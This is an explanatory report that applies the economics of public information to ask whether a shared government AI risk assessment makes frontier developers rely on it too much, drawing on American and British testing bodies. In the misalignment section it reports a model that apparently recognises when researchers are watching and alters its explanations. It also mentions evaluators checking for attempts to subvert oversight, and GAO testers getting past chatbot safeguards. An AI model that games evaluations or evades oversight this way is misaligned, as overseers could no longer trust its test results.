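# Does one shared government risk assessment make AI developers rely on it too much?

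## What is a common risk assessment, and what would it mean to rely on it too much?

A common assessment is a single judgement of an AI model's risk that one body makes and several decision-makers use. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom now test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and the companies that build them can consider the findings when deciding what to release. Economists have found that when every member of a group sees the same evidence, and each has some reason to do what the others do, the members can rely on that evidence more than its accuracy justifies. This can leave the whole group worse off than it would have been without the evidence.

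Suppose five developers have new models of about the same capability. Each has tested how much a model at this level would help someone break into a company's network, and has scored that help from 0 to 100. Each will hold its model back if its best estimate is 50 or more. Their scores are 50, 58, 62, 66 and 74 (all scores in this example are invented), so none of them would release its model based on its own evidence. Then a government testing centre gives all five the same assessment, a score of 40 for models at this level.

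Each company's own result is a private signal, evidence that only one decision-maker has. The 40 is a public signal because all the decision-makers see it and each knows that the others see it. A public signal can be confidential. A closed briefing to five companies in one room produces one, because each company sees the others hear it, but a letter to one company does not, however important it is.

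### How much weight does an accurate assessment deserve?

That depends on precision, the accuracy of a signal, which statisticians measure as one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the government's test and the companies' tests are all typically off by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The variance is 10 × 10 = 100, so the precision is 1/100, or 0.01. If a is the precision of the public signal (the government's test) and b is the precision of each private signal (a company's test), then a and b both equal 0.01 in this example.

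A developer that puts weight w on the government's score and 1 − w on its own gets an estimate whose error has a variance of

w²/a + (1 − w)²/b,

provided that the two errors are unrelated. The best choice of w, if the developer knows nothing else, is a/(a + b), which brings the variance down to 1/(a + b). Two equally precise signals therefore deserve half the weight each. The typical error falls from 10 points to about 7, so a developer that ignored the government would be throwing away something useful.

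If each company gives half the weight to the government's score of 40, the five estimates become 45, 49, 51, 53 and 57. Three companies hold back and two release. Suppose the true score is 60. The government's test has missed by 20 points, which a test of this quality does about one time in twenty, and the miss has lowered all five estimates. This is a common error, meaning a mistake in a shared signal that moves everyone's decision the same way. The two companies that release have made a wrong clearance, judging a dangerous model safe to release, although neither has misused its evidence. Someone who could see all six scores would weight them equally and get 58, but each company sees only its own score and the government's.

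Overreliance goes further than this. If the companies had put 0.8 of the weight on the government's score, their estimates would have ranged from 42 to about 47, and all five would have released. The private results that pointed the right way would not have changed any company's decision.

But a weight of 0.8 can also be correct. If the government's test is typically off by 5 points rather than 10, its variance is 25 and its precision is 0.04. That is four times the precision of a company's test, so the correct weight, a/(a + b), is 0.8. The table shows the typical error of one developer's estimate in each case and the share of the error variance common to all developers.

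| Precision of the government's test | Weight on it | Typical error of a developer's estimate | Share of error variance in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a company's test | 0.5 (correct) | 7.1 points | 50% |
| Same as a company's test | 0.8 | 8.2 points | 94% |
| Four times a company's test | 0.5 | 5.6 points | 20% |
| Four times a company's test | 0.8 (correct) | 4.5 points | 80% |

So heavy use of an assessment doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, and neither do strong similarities among the developers' mistakes. The developers who rely most on the better test have most of their error in common, but their total error is much smaller.

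What counts as too much also depends on whether there is any value in acting alike. Overreliance means giving the public signal more weight than is best for society, given its precision and that value. The weights marked correct in the table apply when nobody gains from agreement and society wants only for each developer's estimate to be as accurate as possible. But a developer may well also want to act as the others do, for fear of being the only company to hold back a product, or the only one to have released it when something goes wrong. The strength of this matching motive, written r, runs from 0 (a developer gains nothing from acting as the others act) to 1 (it cares about nothing else). A matching motive gives a developer a reason besides accuracy to favour the government's score, because its rivals have seen the same number.

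The formula also assumes that the government's evidence is independent of the company's. If the testing centre reruns a company's own tests or borrows its methods, the same flaw can affect both results. Suppose the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Equal weights are still best, but the typical error falls only to about 8.7 points, not 7.1. A company that treated agreement between the two results as independent confirmation would be too confident in them.

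### What is the shared unknown when each developer has a different model?

The example simplifies a little by using one score for five models. Real models differ in ability and safeguards, so a finding about Anthropic's Claude may not apply to Google's Gemini. A common assessment can matter in the way the economists describe only if some unknown quantity affects all the developers' decisions.

A common risk assessment could cover the hazard of a capability level, meaning how much harm would follow if anyone could rent a system with that capability. For a system able to take over a corporate network in an afternoon, the harm depends on how many people would try it, how fast defenders can repair their software and how much damage an intruder can do once inside. A government with access to intelligence on attackers may know more about these factors than any developer does. Because they don't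 depend on which company built the system, what the government learns from one company's model carries over to the next company's.

The other candidate is the error of a test method that the government applies to every model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and publishes some of its results, provided an example in December 2026. Its staff had spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it, the newer one in just over five hours. The simulated network had no human defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-guarded firm would be. But UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' novel behaviour made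 it suspect that they had abilities it hadn't reported. Whether the test overstates or understates a model's abilities on balance, it will probably err in much the same way for any other company's model that UK AISI tests with it.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press a more everyday example for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older tests of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, would check whether an agent had booked the right flight but not how it did so. An agent that made a huge mistake along the way would pass, and so would every other company's agent that made the same mistake.

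A government finding on one developer's model thus combines the model's true risk, the error of the method, and the luck of the particular test run. Only the error of the method is common to all the findings. If that error has a standard deviation of 8 points and luck has a standard deviation of 6, their variances are 64 and 36. These add up to the 100 in the earlier example, so 64 per cent of the error variance is common to every developer's report. This is true even if each developer sees only its own report.

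A common error can occur without a public signal, since five sealed reports can mislead five companies in the same direction. But the economists' mechanism works through each developer's expectation of what the others have seen and will therefore do, and a sealed report supports only a rough guess about that. So who sees each government finding matters as much as its accuracy.

### Who sees the American results?

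The main American body for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024, bringing the number of participating developers to five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions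 with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

Not all of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations produced a public signal. Officials from across government can take part in the tests, and CAISI gave voluntary product improvements as one purpose of the agreements, which implies that developers hear about their own models. CAISI announced no arrangement for telling one developer what it had found in another's model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either. For most of this work, then, a developer appears to receive a private assessment of its own model rather than one shared with other developers.

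A second American process is closer to a common assessment in form. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires several departments to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can volunteer a model for the test. If it crosses the threshold, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Under the order, none of these provisions can be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

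The designation sorts models into only two groups, based on cyber capability alone, to determine which ones the government would like to see early. It does not certify that a model is safe, and a model below the cyber threshold could still be dangerous in biology. A developer in a hurry might be tempted to treat "not covered" as a safety clearance.

There is also nobody in a position to catch a mistake in the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. This objection concerns what this report calls common error, because a badly placed threshold would misclassify every participant's models in the same direction.

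Officials are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean anything from one company to the whole industry. The details were to come in a voluntary framework, which the administration finalised at the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this without describing the contents and said that industry partners would come in to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, reported that the criteria and the test method would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

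In September the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. If both accounts are right, the participating developers may all know the assessment standard but see only their own results. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". If a model goes on sale after such a remark, rivals can infer that the review did not stop it, but not what the reviewers found.

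Before the order, the centre shared its findings more openly through its own reports. In June, officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued. The same officials had the centre take down its May announcement.

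The centre has since moved closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, the Associated Press found that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

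Some critics told the Associated Press that they fear officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry; others think the move could bring the centre prominence and money. The fear alone would change how much weight a finding deserves, even if the testing stayed the same. The good government test in the table has a typical error of 5 points. If developers also suspected political shading, typically of 10 points in an unknown direction, the variance would rise from 25 to 125 and the correct weight would drop from 0.8 to about 0.44. A developer that still gave the test a weight of 0.8 would be relying on it too much.

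### Which findings can everyone read?

The clearest public signals come from UK AISI. Anyone can read its post on Zero Energy, and every developer knows that its competitors have read it too. But these findings depend on companies giving the institute access to their models. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two firms' new models. It had regained access by October, according to the newsletter thezvi. The December results covered only OpenAI models, with tests of other companies' models still to come.

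One American assessment also came out after the June halt. On 23 July the two governments' institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is not among the five developers with agreements. A chart in the assessment compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. The chart's error bars show 95 per cent confidence intervals, so a developer can see both the result and its precision, which is most of what it would need to weigh the result against its own tests.

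In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, released a report that is also open to everyone but much harder to weigh. Its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The detailed findings don't name the individual platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, so developers mainly learn about the whole industry's safeguards as they stood in spring 2026. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the platforms. A developer that weighed evidence by its precision would give the report little weight in a decision about any one model.

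## How can a more accurate public signal leave everyone worse off?

A developer that wants to match its rivals' choices can use a government assessment both as evidence about risk and as a clue to what those rivals will do. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Morris and Shin found that when everyone in a group uses a public signal in both ways, increasing its accuracy over some range leaves the whole group worse off.

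They had central banks and statistics offices in mind. Australia had moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of concern that noise in the monthly ones was making markets too volatile, and some commentators said flawed British earnings figures had led to needlessly tight credit in 1998.

### Why would a rational developer give the assessment extra weight?

In the model, each member of a large group chooses a number, which should be close to an unknown quantity, θ. For developers, let the number be a level of caution from 0 to 100, and let the right level be the true risk score. If dᵢ is developer i's choice, its payoff is

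−(1 − r)(dᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between that developer's choice and the others' choices, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across the group. The first term penalises the developer for getting the risk wrong, and the second penalises it for choosing further from the others than the average developer does. The matching motive, r, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

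Because the second term compares each developer with the average, one developer's gain from matching is always a loss to the others. These gains and losses cancel across the group, so all that matters for society is how far each choice is from the true risk. In other words, r*, the socially best matching weight, is zero in this model. (Release decisions may be different, if society gains something when developers act alike.)

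No single member of a large group can shift the average, so each developer does best by choosing

dᵢ = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of the average choice).

In the earlier example, the company's own test gave 62 and the government's gave 40. If the two tests are equally precise, the company's best estimate of the risk is 51. To match its rivals, it must also guess what they will choose. It can't see their test scores, but those tests measure the same risk, so its best guess for the average rival's score is also 51. A rival with that score would average it with the government's 40, so the company expects its rivals' estimates to average 45.5, which is lower than its own.

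With r at 0.75, the company would choose 0.25 × 51 + 0.75 × 45.5, or about 46.9. That amounts to a weight of 0.69 on the government's score, up from the accurate 0.5. But the rivals are doing the same sum. If they all use a weight of 0.69, their average choice will be nearer 43.4, so the company moves to 45.3, a weight of 0.76. The process settles at a choice of 44.4 and a weight of 0.8. In general, the weight on the public signal in equilibrium is

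a/(a + b(1 − r)),

whereas the accurate weight is a/(a + b). A developer with a matching motive of 0.75 treats its own test as if it were a quarter as precise as it really is.

This weight of 0.8 led all five companies to release a dangerous model in the earlier example. None of them reasoned badly, because given what the others are doing, any company that gave more weight to its own test would expect a lower payoff. The government's score directly affects its rivals' choices, whereas its own score helps it predict those choices only by providing evidence about the risk.

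Each further guess about other people's guesses lies closer to the public signal. The company's own score is 62, its estimate is 51, its estimate of the others' average estimate is 45.5, its estimate of their estimate of everyone's estimate is 42.75, and so on toward 40. In *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin* (2003), the Princeton economist Lars Svensson wondered how far real firms would take this and suggested two shortcuts. A firm might stop after a few steps, or it might assume that everyone else simply believes the public signal. If the company stopped at 45.5, its weight on the government's score would be 0.69. If it assumed that the others simply believed the 40, the weight would be 0.875. Limited reasoning could therefore make overreliance milder or worse, depending on the shortcut.

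With only five developers, each one's choice would noticeably shift the average, which weakens the incentive to match the others for a given payoff. The formulas still work if r is the weight each developer gives to its rivals' average choice when making its own.

A developer could also want to differ from its rivals, since the only company to release a new product has the market to itself. Morris and Shin found that this motive leads to too little reliance on the shared signal. If each company moved half a point away from its rivals for every point it expected them to move, and the two tests were equally precise, developers would give the government's score a weight of only 0.4.

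### What does the extra weight cost?

The average squared error of the developers' choices, which is society's expected loss in the model, is

[a + b(1 − r)²]/[a + b(1 − r)]².

This is the error formula from the previous section, w²/a + (1 − w)²/b, with the equilibrium weight substituted for w. The table gives its value for b = 1 and r = 0.75. Developers who have only their own tests have a loss of 1. The second column gives the typical error of the government's test if, as in the earlier example, a company's test is typically off by 10 points.

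| Precision of the government's test (a) | Its typical error | Accurate weight | Weight developers give it | Expected loss | Loss at the accurate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | – | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 28 points | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 14 points | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
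| 4 | 5 points | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A test that is typically off by 28 points still provides some information. Developers who gave it a weight of 0.11 would cut their loss to 0.89. Instead, they give it three times that weight, and their loss is 1.33, a third more than if the government had published nothing.

If the government's typical error were 50 points, developers would give the result a weight of only 0.14, and the loss would be lower, at 1.22. Reducing the error from 50 points to 28 therefore raises the loss, because developers' reliance grows faster than the improvement justifies. Reducing the error further lowers the loss. At 14 points the assessment does no net harm, and at 10 it is clearly useful.

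Developers rely too much on the government's result in every row with a test, since the loss is always higher than it would be at the accurate weight. Much less often, the test leaves them worse off than having no test. When the tests are equally precise, developers give the government's result far too much weight but are still much better off than if they hadn't seen it. So evidence that developers rely too much on an assessment is not enough to show that the government should withhold it.

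Better private evidence, on the other hand, always reduces the loss. Suppose the government's precision is 0.125 and somebody offers to double the precision of either the government's test or the companies' tests. Doubling the government's would bring the loss from 1.33 down to 1.25. Doubling the companies' would bring it down to 0.64. (This takes the private evidence as given; if it is costly, a public signal may also reduce how much of it companies gather.)

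### How inaccurate does the assessment have to be?

There are two thresholds here. The first concerns a government that already issues an assessment and could make it slightly more precise. The slope of the loss, as a rises, has the same sign as

(2r − 1)(1 − r)b − a.

More precision therefore does harm only when a is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)b. If r is 0.5 or less, this can't happen.

The second concerns whether to issue the assessment at all. Without it, developers use only their own tests and the loss is 1/b. If we set the loss formula equal to 1/b and multiply out, the b² terms cancel, leaving a = (2r − 1)b. The assessment is worse than none only when its precision, a, is below this value.

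| Matching motive (r) | More precision does harm if a is below | The signal is worse than none if a is below | Government error at the second threshold, if a company's is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never | never | – |
| 0.6 | 0.08b | 0.2b | 22 points |
| 0.75 | 0.125b | 0.5b | 14 points |
| 0.9 | 0.08b | 0.8b | 11 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01b | 0.98b | 10.1 points |

The first threshold peaks at one-eighth of b, when r is 0.75, and then falls as r increases, because developers who care almost only about matching will follow the public signal however poor it is, and so are better off with a good one. The second threshold keeps rising because these developers ignore nearly all their own evidence.

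Between the two thresholds, making an assessment more precise helps developers, but they would be better off without it. If r is 0.75 and the government's precision is 0.3b, every improvement helps, but developers would do better with no assessment until the precision passes 0.5b. That threshold is higher when developers' own information is more precise. Morris and Shin concluded that a government with a limit on how precise it can be should publish either the best signal it can produce or nothing.

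### Is the harm too rare to matter?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that reuses the original's title, argued that the result supports openness, though many readers had taken it as a warning against it. He used the same model. Extra precision does harm only if the variance of the public signal's error is more than eight times that of a private signal. Eight is the lowest threshold, and at r = 5/8 or 7/8 it is 10⅔. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm does, and Svensson cited work by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He therefore considered equal precision a conservative assumption. An equally precise public signal is always better than none, because (2r − 1)b is always less than b.

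He also objected to assuming that the public starts with no information, because it always has some. In the model, the precisions of independent public signals add up. Suppose r is 0.75, b is 1, and developers already share public evidence with a precision of 0.125. A new assessment with the same precision raises a to 0.25 and reduces the loss from 1.33 to 1.25. If that assessment had been the first public evidence, it would have raised the loss from 1.00 to 1.33. AI developers can already read published research and UK AISI's posts, so a new government assessment would rarely be the first public evidence they have.

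In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (*Social Value of Public Information*, 2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions. They noted that the second threshold is the relevant one for deciding whether to disclose information, and that it can be quite high, approaching b as r approaches 1. Whether a particular signal is precise enough, they wrote, is then an empirical question whose answer depends on the context.

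They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share an error. Two people each have a private signal whose error has a variance of 0.5, half of it common to both. The central bank has one source affected by this common error and one independent source. If the common error is twice as large in the bank's first source as in the private signals, the best combination of the two sources gives a public signal with an error variance of 0.5. Using only the independent source gives a variance of 1. With r at 0.5, their formula gives a loss of 0.39 when the bank publishes the more accurate signal and 0.35 when it publishes the less accurate one. The more accurate signal does worse because it repeats an error already in the private signals.

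This example is a weaker argument for publishing nothing than it looks, because the loss would then be 0.5. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the common error is no larger in the bank's source than in the private signals. Under that assumption, publishing the best estimate reduces the loss to 0.20. Still, a government that based its assessment on developers' own results could do less good than one with a cruder but independent test.

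James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, gave another reply to Svensson. They modelled a central bank that acts on the economy directly as well as making announcements, and found considerably stronger support for Morris and Shin's conclusions. The American government's position is closer to Morris and Shin's original model, in which the authority only makes announcements, because its testing process is voluntary.

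Svensson's defence of equal precision also depends on what society wants. So far each developer's error has counted separately, but Morris and Shin also considered a planner who wants the average choice to be close to the truth. Averaging tends to cancel the errors in private signals, but not the error in the public signal, which everyone shares. If five companies use only their own tests, each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points. If they also use an equally precise government test, the average is typically off by about 5.5 points even with no matching motive, and by about 8 with r at 0.75. To improve the average, the government's test would need more than three times the precision of a company's test with no matching motive, and more than 4.5 times with r at 0.75.

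How much this matters for AI depends partly on whether the companies' errors are independent. If their tests share flaws, the errors will cancel much less. Society also has to care about more than the industry's average level of caution, because a single badly safeguarded model can do great damage. Still, equal precision is a less safe benchmark than Svensson suggested.

The effect of public information may also depend on who wants to match whom. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2026) studied people who each want to match particular others, and counted the benefit of matching as a benefit to society. Public information always helped when everyone's links were equally strong, but it could do harm when a small, tightly linked core overreacted to the public signal and others had to follow. In a three-person example, a newcomer wants to match one of two people who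 mainly want to match each other. The public signal can hurt the newcomer only if it is less than about a quarter as precise as each private signal. A small AI company that follows one of two leading developers could be in a similar position, but the harm would still require an imprecise public signal.

### Does a government know more than a developer?

Precision is much harder to measure for AI than for monetary policy. The Romers could compare forecasts with what the economy went on to do. If a developer holds back a model because a test suggested it was dangerous, nobody finds out how much harm it would have done. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 test findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, but it examined whether companies acted on the findings, not whether they were right.

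Svensson's argument from resources doesn't carry over well either. The American centre's small budget has to cover every participating developer's models, and the Associated Press reported that the centre lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The government has some advantages that money can't easily buy. It has tested models from several competing companies, and its evaluators give feedback through a task force that CAISI convened of national security experts from different agencies.

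The relevant precision is about the risk, which depends on both what a model can do and what would follow if people used it. A developer may know more about the first and a government more about the second, a difference that a single figure for relative precision doesn't show. Suppose the developer's error variance is 20 for capability and 80 for consequences, while the government's is 80 and 20. Each has a total of 100, so their overall scores are equally precise, and averaging them gives a typical error of about 7.1 points. If the developer could see the two parts of the government's assessment separately and weight each by its precision, the typical error would be about 5.7.

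The case for a government assessment is probably strongest for cyber risk, because the classified benchmark can draw on what intelligence agencies know about attackers. With a matching motive of 0.75 and a typical developer error of 10 points, the government's typical error could be as high as 14 points before its assessment became worse than none. A well-run cyber test seems likely to meet that standard, but outsiders can't check because the White House did not disclose the framework's testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

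Both governments and developers have been studying the risks of biological and chemical weapons. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Belfer Center study, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that companies and the American and British institutes are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. Governments may have classified knowledge of weapons programmes, while developers know how their models respond to the relevant questions. Either side's precision is hard to quantify, as a recent chemistry test illustrates. CAISSI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best got about 67 per cent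 right.

With 600 questions, the sampling error on an exam score of 67 per cent is only about 2 percentage points. But it is much less certain whether a novice with the model's help could actually make a chemical weapon, and the exam could be very imprecise evidence about that. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Using a test that no developer has trained on helps accuracy, and it also helps independence because the test is less likely to repeat an error in the developer's own results. So it is unclear whether a is above or below b for biological and chemical risk.

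A developer's advantage should be greatest for misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developer's intentions. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's list of the materials on offer, which thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives an idea of what a developer has. It includes saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight and whether they have tried to do so inside OpenAI.

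Even these assessors see less than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The government's agreements, as CAISI announced them, provide access to models but do not mention training records. Tom's Hardware described the centre's core work as cyber, biological and chemical testing. The government may still have useful evidence on misalignment, but there is little reason here to expect that evidence to be as precise as the developer's.

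Suppose the government's typical error on misalignment is 30 points, each developer's is 10, and the matching motive is 0.75. The government's precision is then one-ninth of a developer's, which is below both thresholds. A shared assessment would raise the developers' typical error from 10 points to about 11.5, and a slightly more accurate assessment would raise it slightly further. Misalignment is the most plausible place for Morris and Shin's result to apply.

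However, a developer's evidence on misalignment may be much less precise than its volume suggests. In one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI also found that Astra had begun to recognise when researchers were watching it and to alter its explanations. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test could fool both the developer and the government, and their agreement would then be very weak evidence that the model is safe. If the developers' typical error were really 30 points, the same as the government's, and the two errors were independent, the government's assessment would reduce the developers' error to about 25 points. So the government's test could do harm or good, depending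 on how reliable the developers' own tests are.

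## When is it good for release decisions to move together?

In Morris and Shin's model, agreement among developers has no value to society, so r*, the socially best matching weight, is zero. That is reasonable for traders trying to outguess one another, but less obviously right for companies whose safeguards protect the same public. If attackers can rent whichever model has the weakest safeguards, a company achieves little by tightening its own unless its rivals do too.

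Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, studied cases where agreement can have any value to society, positive or negative. Their decision-makers have the same kinds of evidence as Morris and Shin's, but the payoffs can take many more forms. To define r*, Angeletos and Pavan imagined a planner who can tell each developer how to use its evidence but can't pass one developer's evidence to another. The planner picks the rule with the best average results, and r* is the matching motive that would make self-interested developers follow that rule without being told.

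Developers then rely too much on the public signal if their own matching motive, r, is greater than r*, and too little if it is smaller. Bassetto (2024), in *More on Social Value of Information*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives society's loss in a convenient form. With w as the weight on the public signal, the loss is proportional to

(1 − w)²/b + (1 − r*)w²/a.

The weight that minimises the loss is a/(a + b(1 − r*)), which is the developers' own formula with r* in place of r. In the table, the government's test and a company's test are equally precise (a = b = 1) and r is 0.75. Without a government test, the loss would be 1 in every row.

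| Socially best matching weight (r*) | Best weight on the government's score | Weight developers give it | Loss at the best weight | Loss at the developers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The developers behave identically in all four rows, but they rely on the government far too much in the first, exactly the right amount in the third and slightly too little in the fourth. Watching how developers use an assessment is therefore not enough to tell whether they rely on it too much. As Bassetto points out, private behaviour doesn't reveal these effects on other people.

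### What does agreement cost?

The loss has two parts, dispersion and volatility. Dispersion, (1 − w)²/b, is the spread of the developers' choices around their average, caused by errors in their private tests. Volatility, w²/a, is the movement of that average away from the truth, caused by the error in the government's test. Putting more weight on the government's score reduces dispersion and increases volatility.

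In the earlier example, the five companies' own scores average 62, the government's score is 40, and the true score is 60. If the companies ignore the government's score, their average is 2 points too high, with a standard deviation of 8. If they give the government's score half the weight, their average is 9 points too low and the standard deviation falls to 4. With a weight of 0.8, the companies almost agree, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but their average is nearly 16 points too low.

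Which of these is worst depends on whether volatility or dispersion does more harm. r* is 1 minus the ratio of the harm per unit of volatility to the harm per unit of dispersion. If the two are equally harmful, r* is zero, as in Morris and Shin's model. If dispersion is four times as harmful as the same amount of volatility, r* is 0.75, and if it is half as harmful, r* is −1. The planner in the previous section who cared only about the average choice is an extreme case, for whom dispersion does no harm.

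Overreliance still doesn't have to make the assessment worse than no assessment. Setting the loss equal to 1/b, as before, shows that this happens only if

a < (2r − 1 − r*)b.

An assessment, however poor, can do net harm only if r, the matching motive, is more than halfway from r* to 1. If r* is 0.5, for instance, r must exceed 0.75. Suppose r is 0.75 and a company's typical error is 10 points. If r* is zero, the government's typical error can be as high as 14 points before its assessment does net harm. If r* is 0.25, the limit is 20 points.

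A negative r* makes the test much harder to pass. When r* is −1, the government's typical error must be below about 8 points, so an assessment only as precise as a company's own test does harm. Svensson's reassuring result about equally precise signals therefore holds only if volatility is not much more harmful than dispersion.

When r* is higher than r, however, better private evidence can do harm. Suppose society values agreement highly (r* = 0.9), developers don't value it (r = 0), and a is 1. Doubling the precision of the developers' own tests from 0.25 to 0.5 then raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.27, because each developer becomes more confident in its own result and moves further from the others. AI developers are unlikely to fit this description, but the example shows that advice to rely on one's own evidence isn't always good for the group.

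### Why did economists reach different verdicts?

Angeletos and Pavan give an example in which agreement has a large social value. Investors decide how much to put into a new industry, and each one's return depends partly on how much the others invest. An investor who puts in more raises the others' returns but doesn't count that benefit when choosing, so r* is twice r. If r is 0.375 and the public and private signals are equally precise, investors give the public signal a weight of 0.62, but the best weight is 0.8. Investment should therefore swing more with public news than it does, even though the existing swings may look like herding.

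Prices are another example. A firm with some monopoly power wants to keep its price close to its rivals', and this can be good for society even though the motive comes from a market imperfection. If firms' prices differ only because their information does, customers buy the wrong mix of goods. Angeletos and Pavan note that models of this kind can have an r* above r because this dispersion is harmful.

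In *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011) examined the question in a fuller model of the business cycle. Firms and workers must decide how much to produce before they know conditions elsewhere in the economy. Demand for each firm's product depends on total output, so each firm has a reason to produce more when it expects others to do so. When the shocks to the economy come from technology or people's tastes, better public information always raises welfare, however strong firms' incentive to match each other is, because the benefit of less dispersion in prices outweighs the harm from any extra volatility in output. They therefore call Morris and Shin's lessons "inapplicable" to business cycles.

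However, Angeletos and colleagues found that more information can do harm when the shocks are changes in firms' monopoly power or in labour market distortions, because firms then respond to news in socially undesirable ways. In a numerical exercise, they used an existing estimate of how much each kind of shock matters in the American economy and found that technology shocks were common enough for information to be beneficial overall.

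In this work, whether Morris and Shin's warning applies depends on why people want to match one another, whether anyone else benefits when they do, and what the news is about. A developer's reasons for watching its rivals are a good place to start.

### Why would a developer want to match its rivals?

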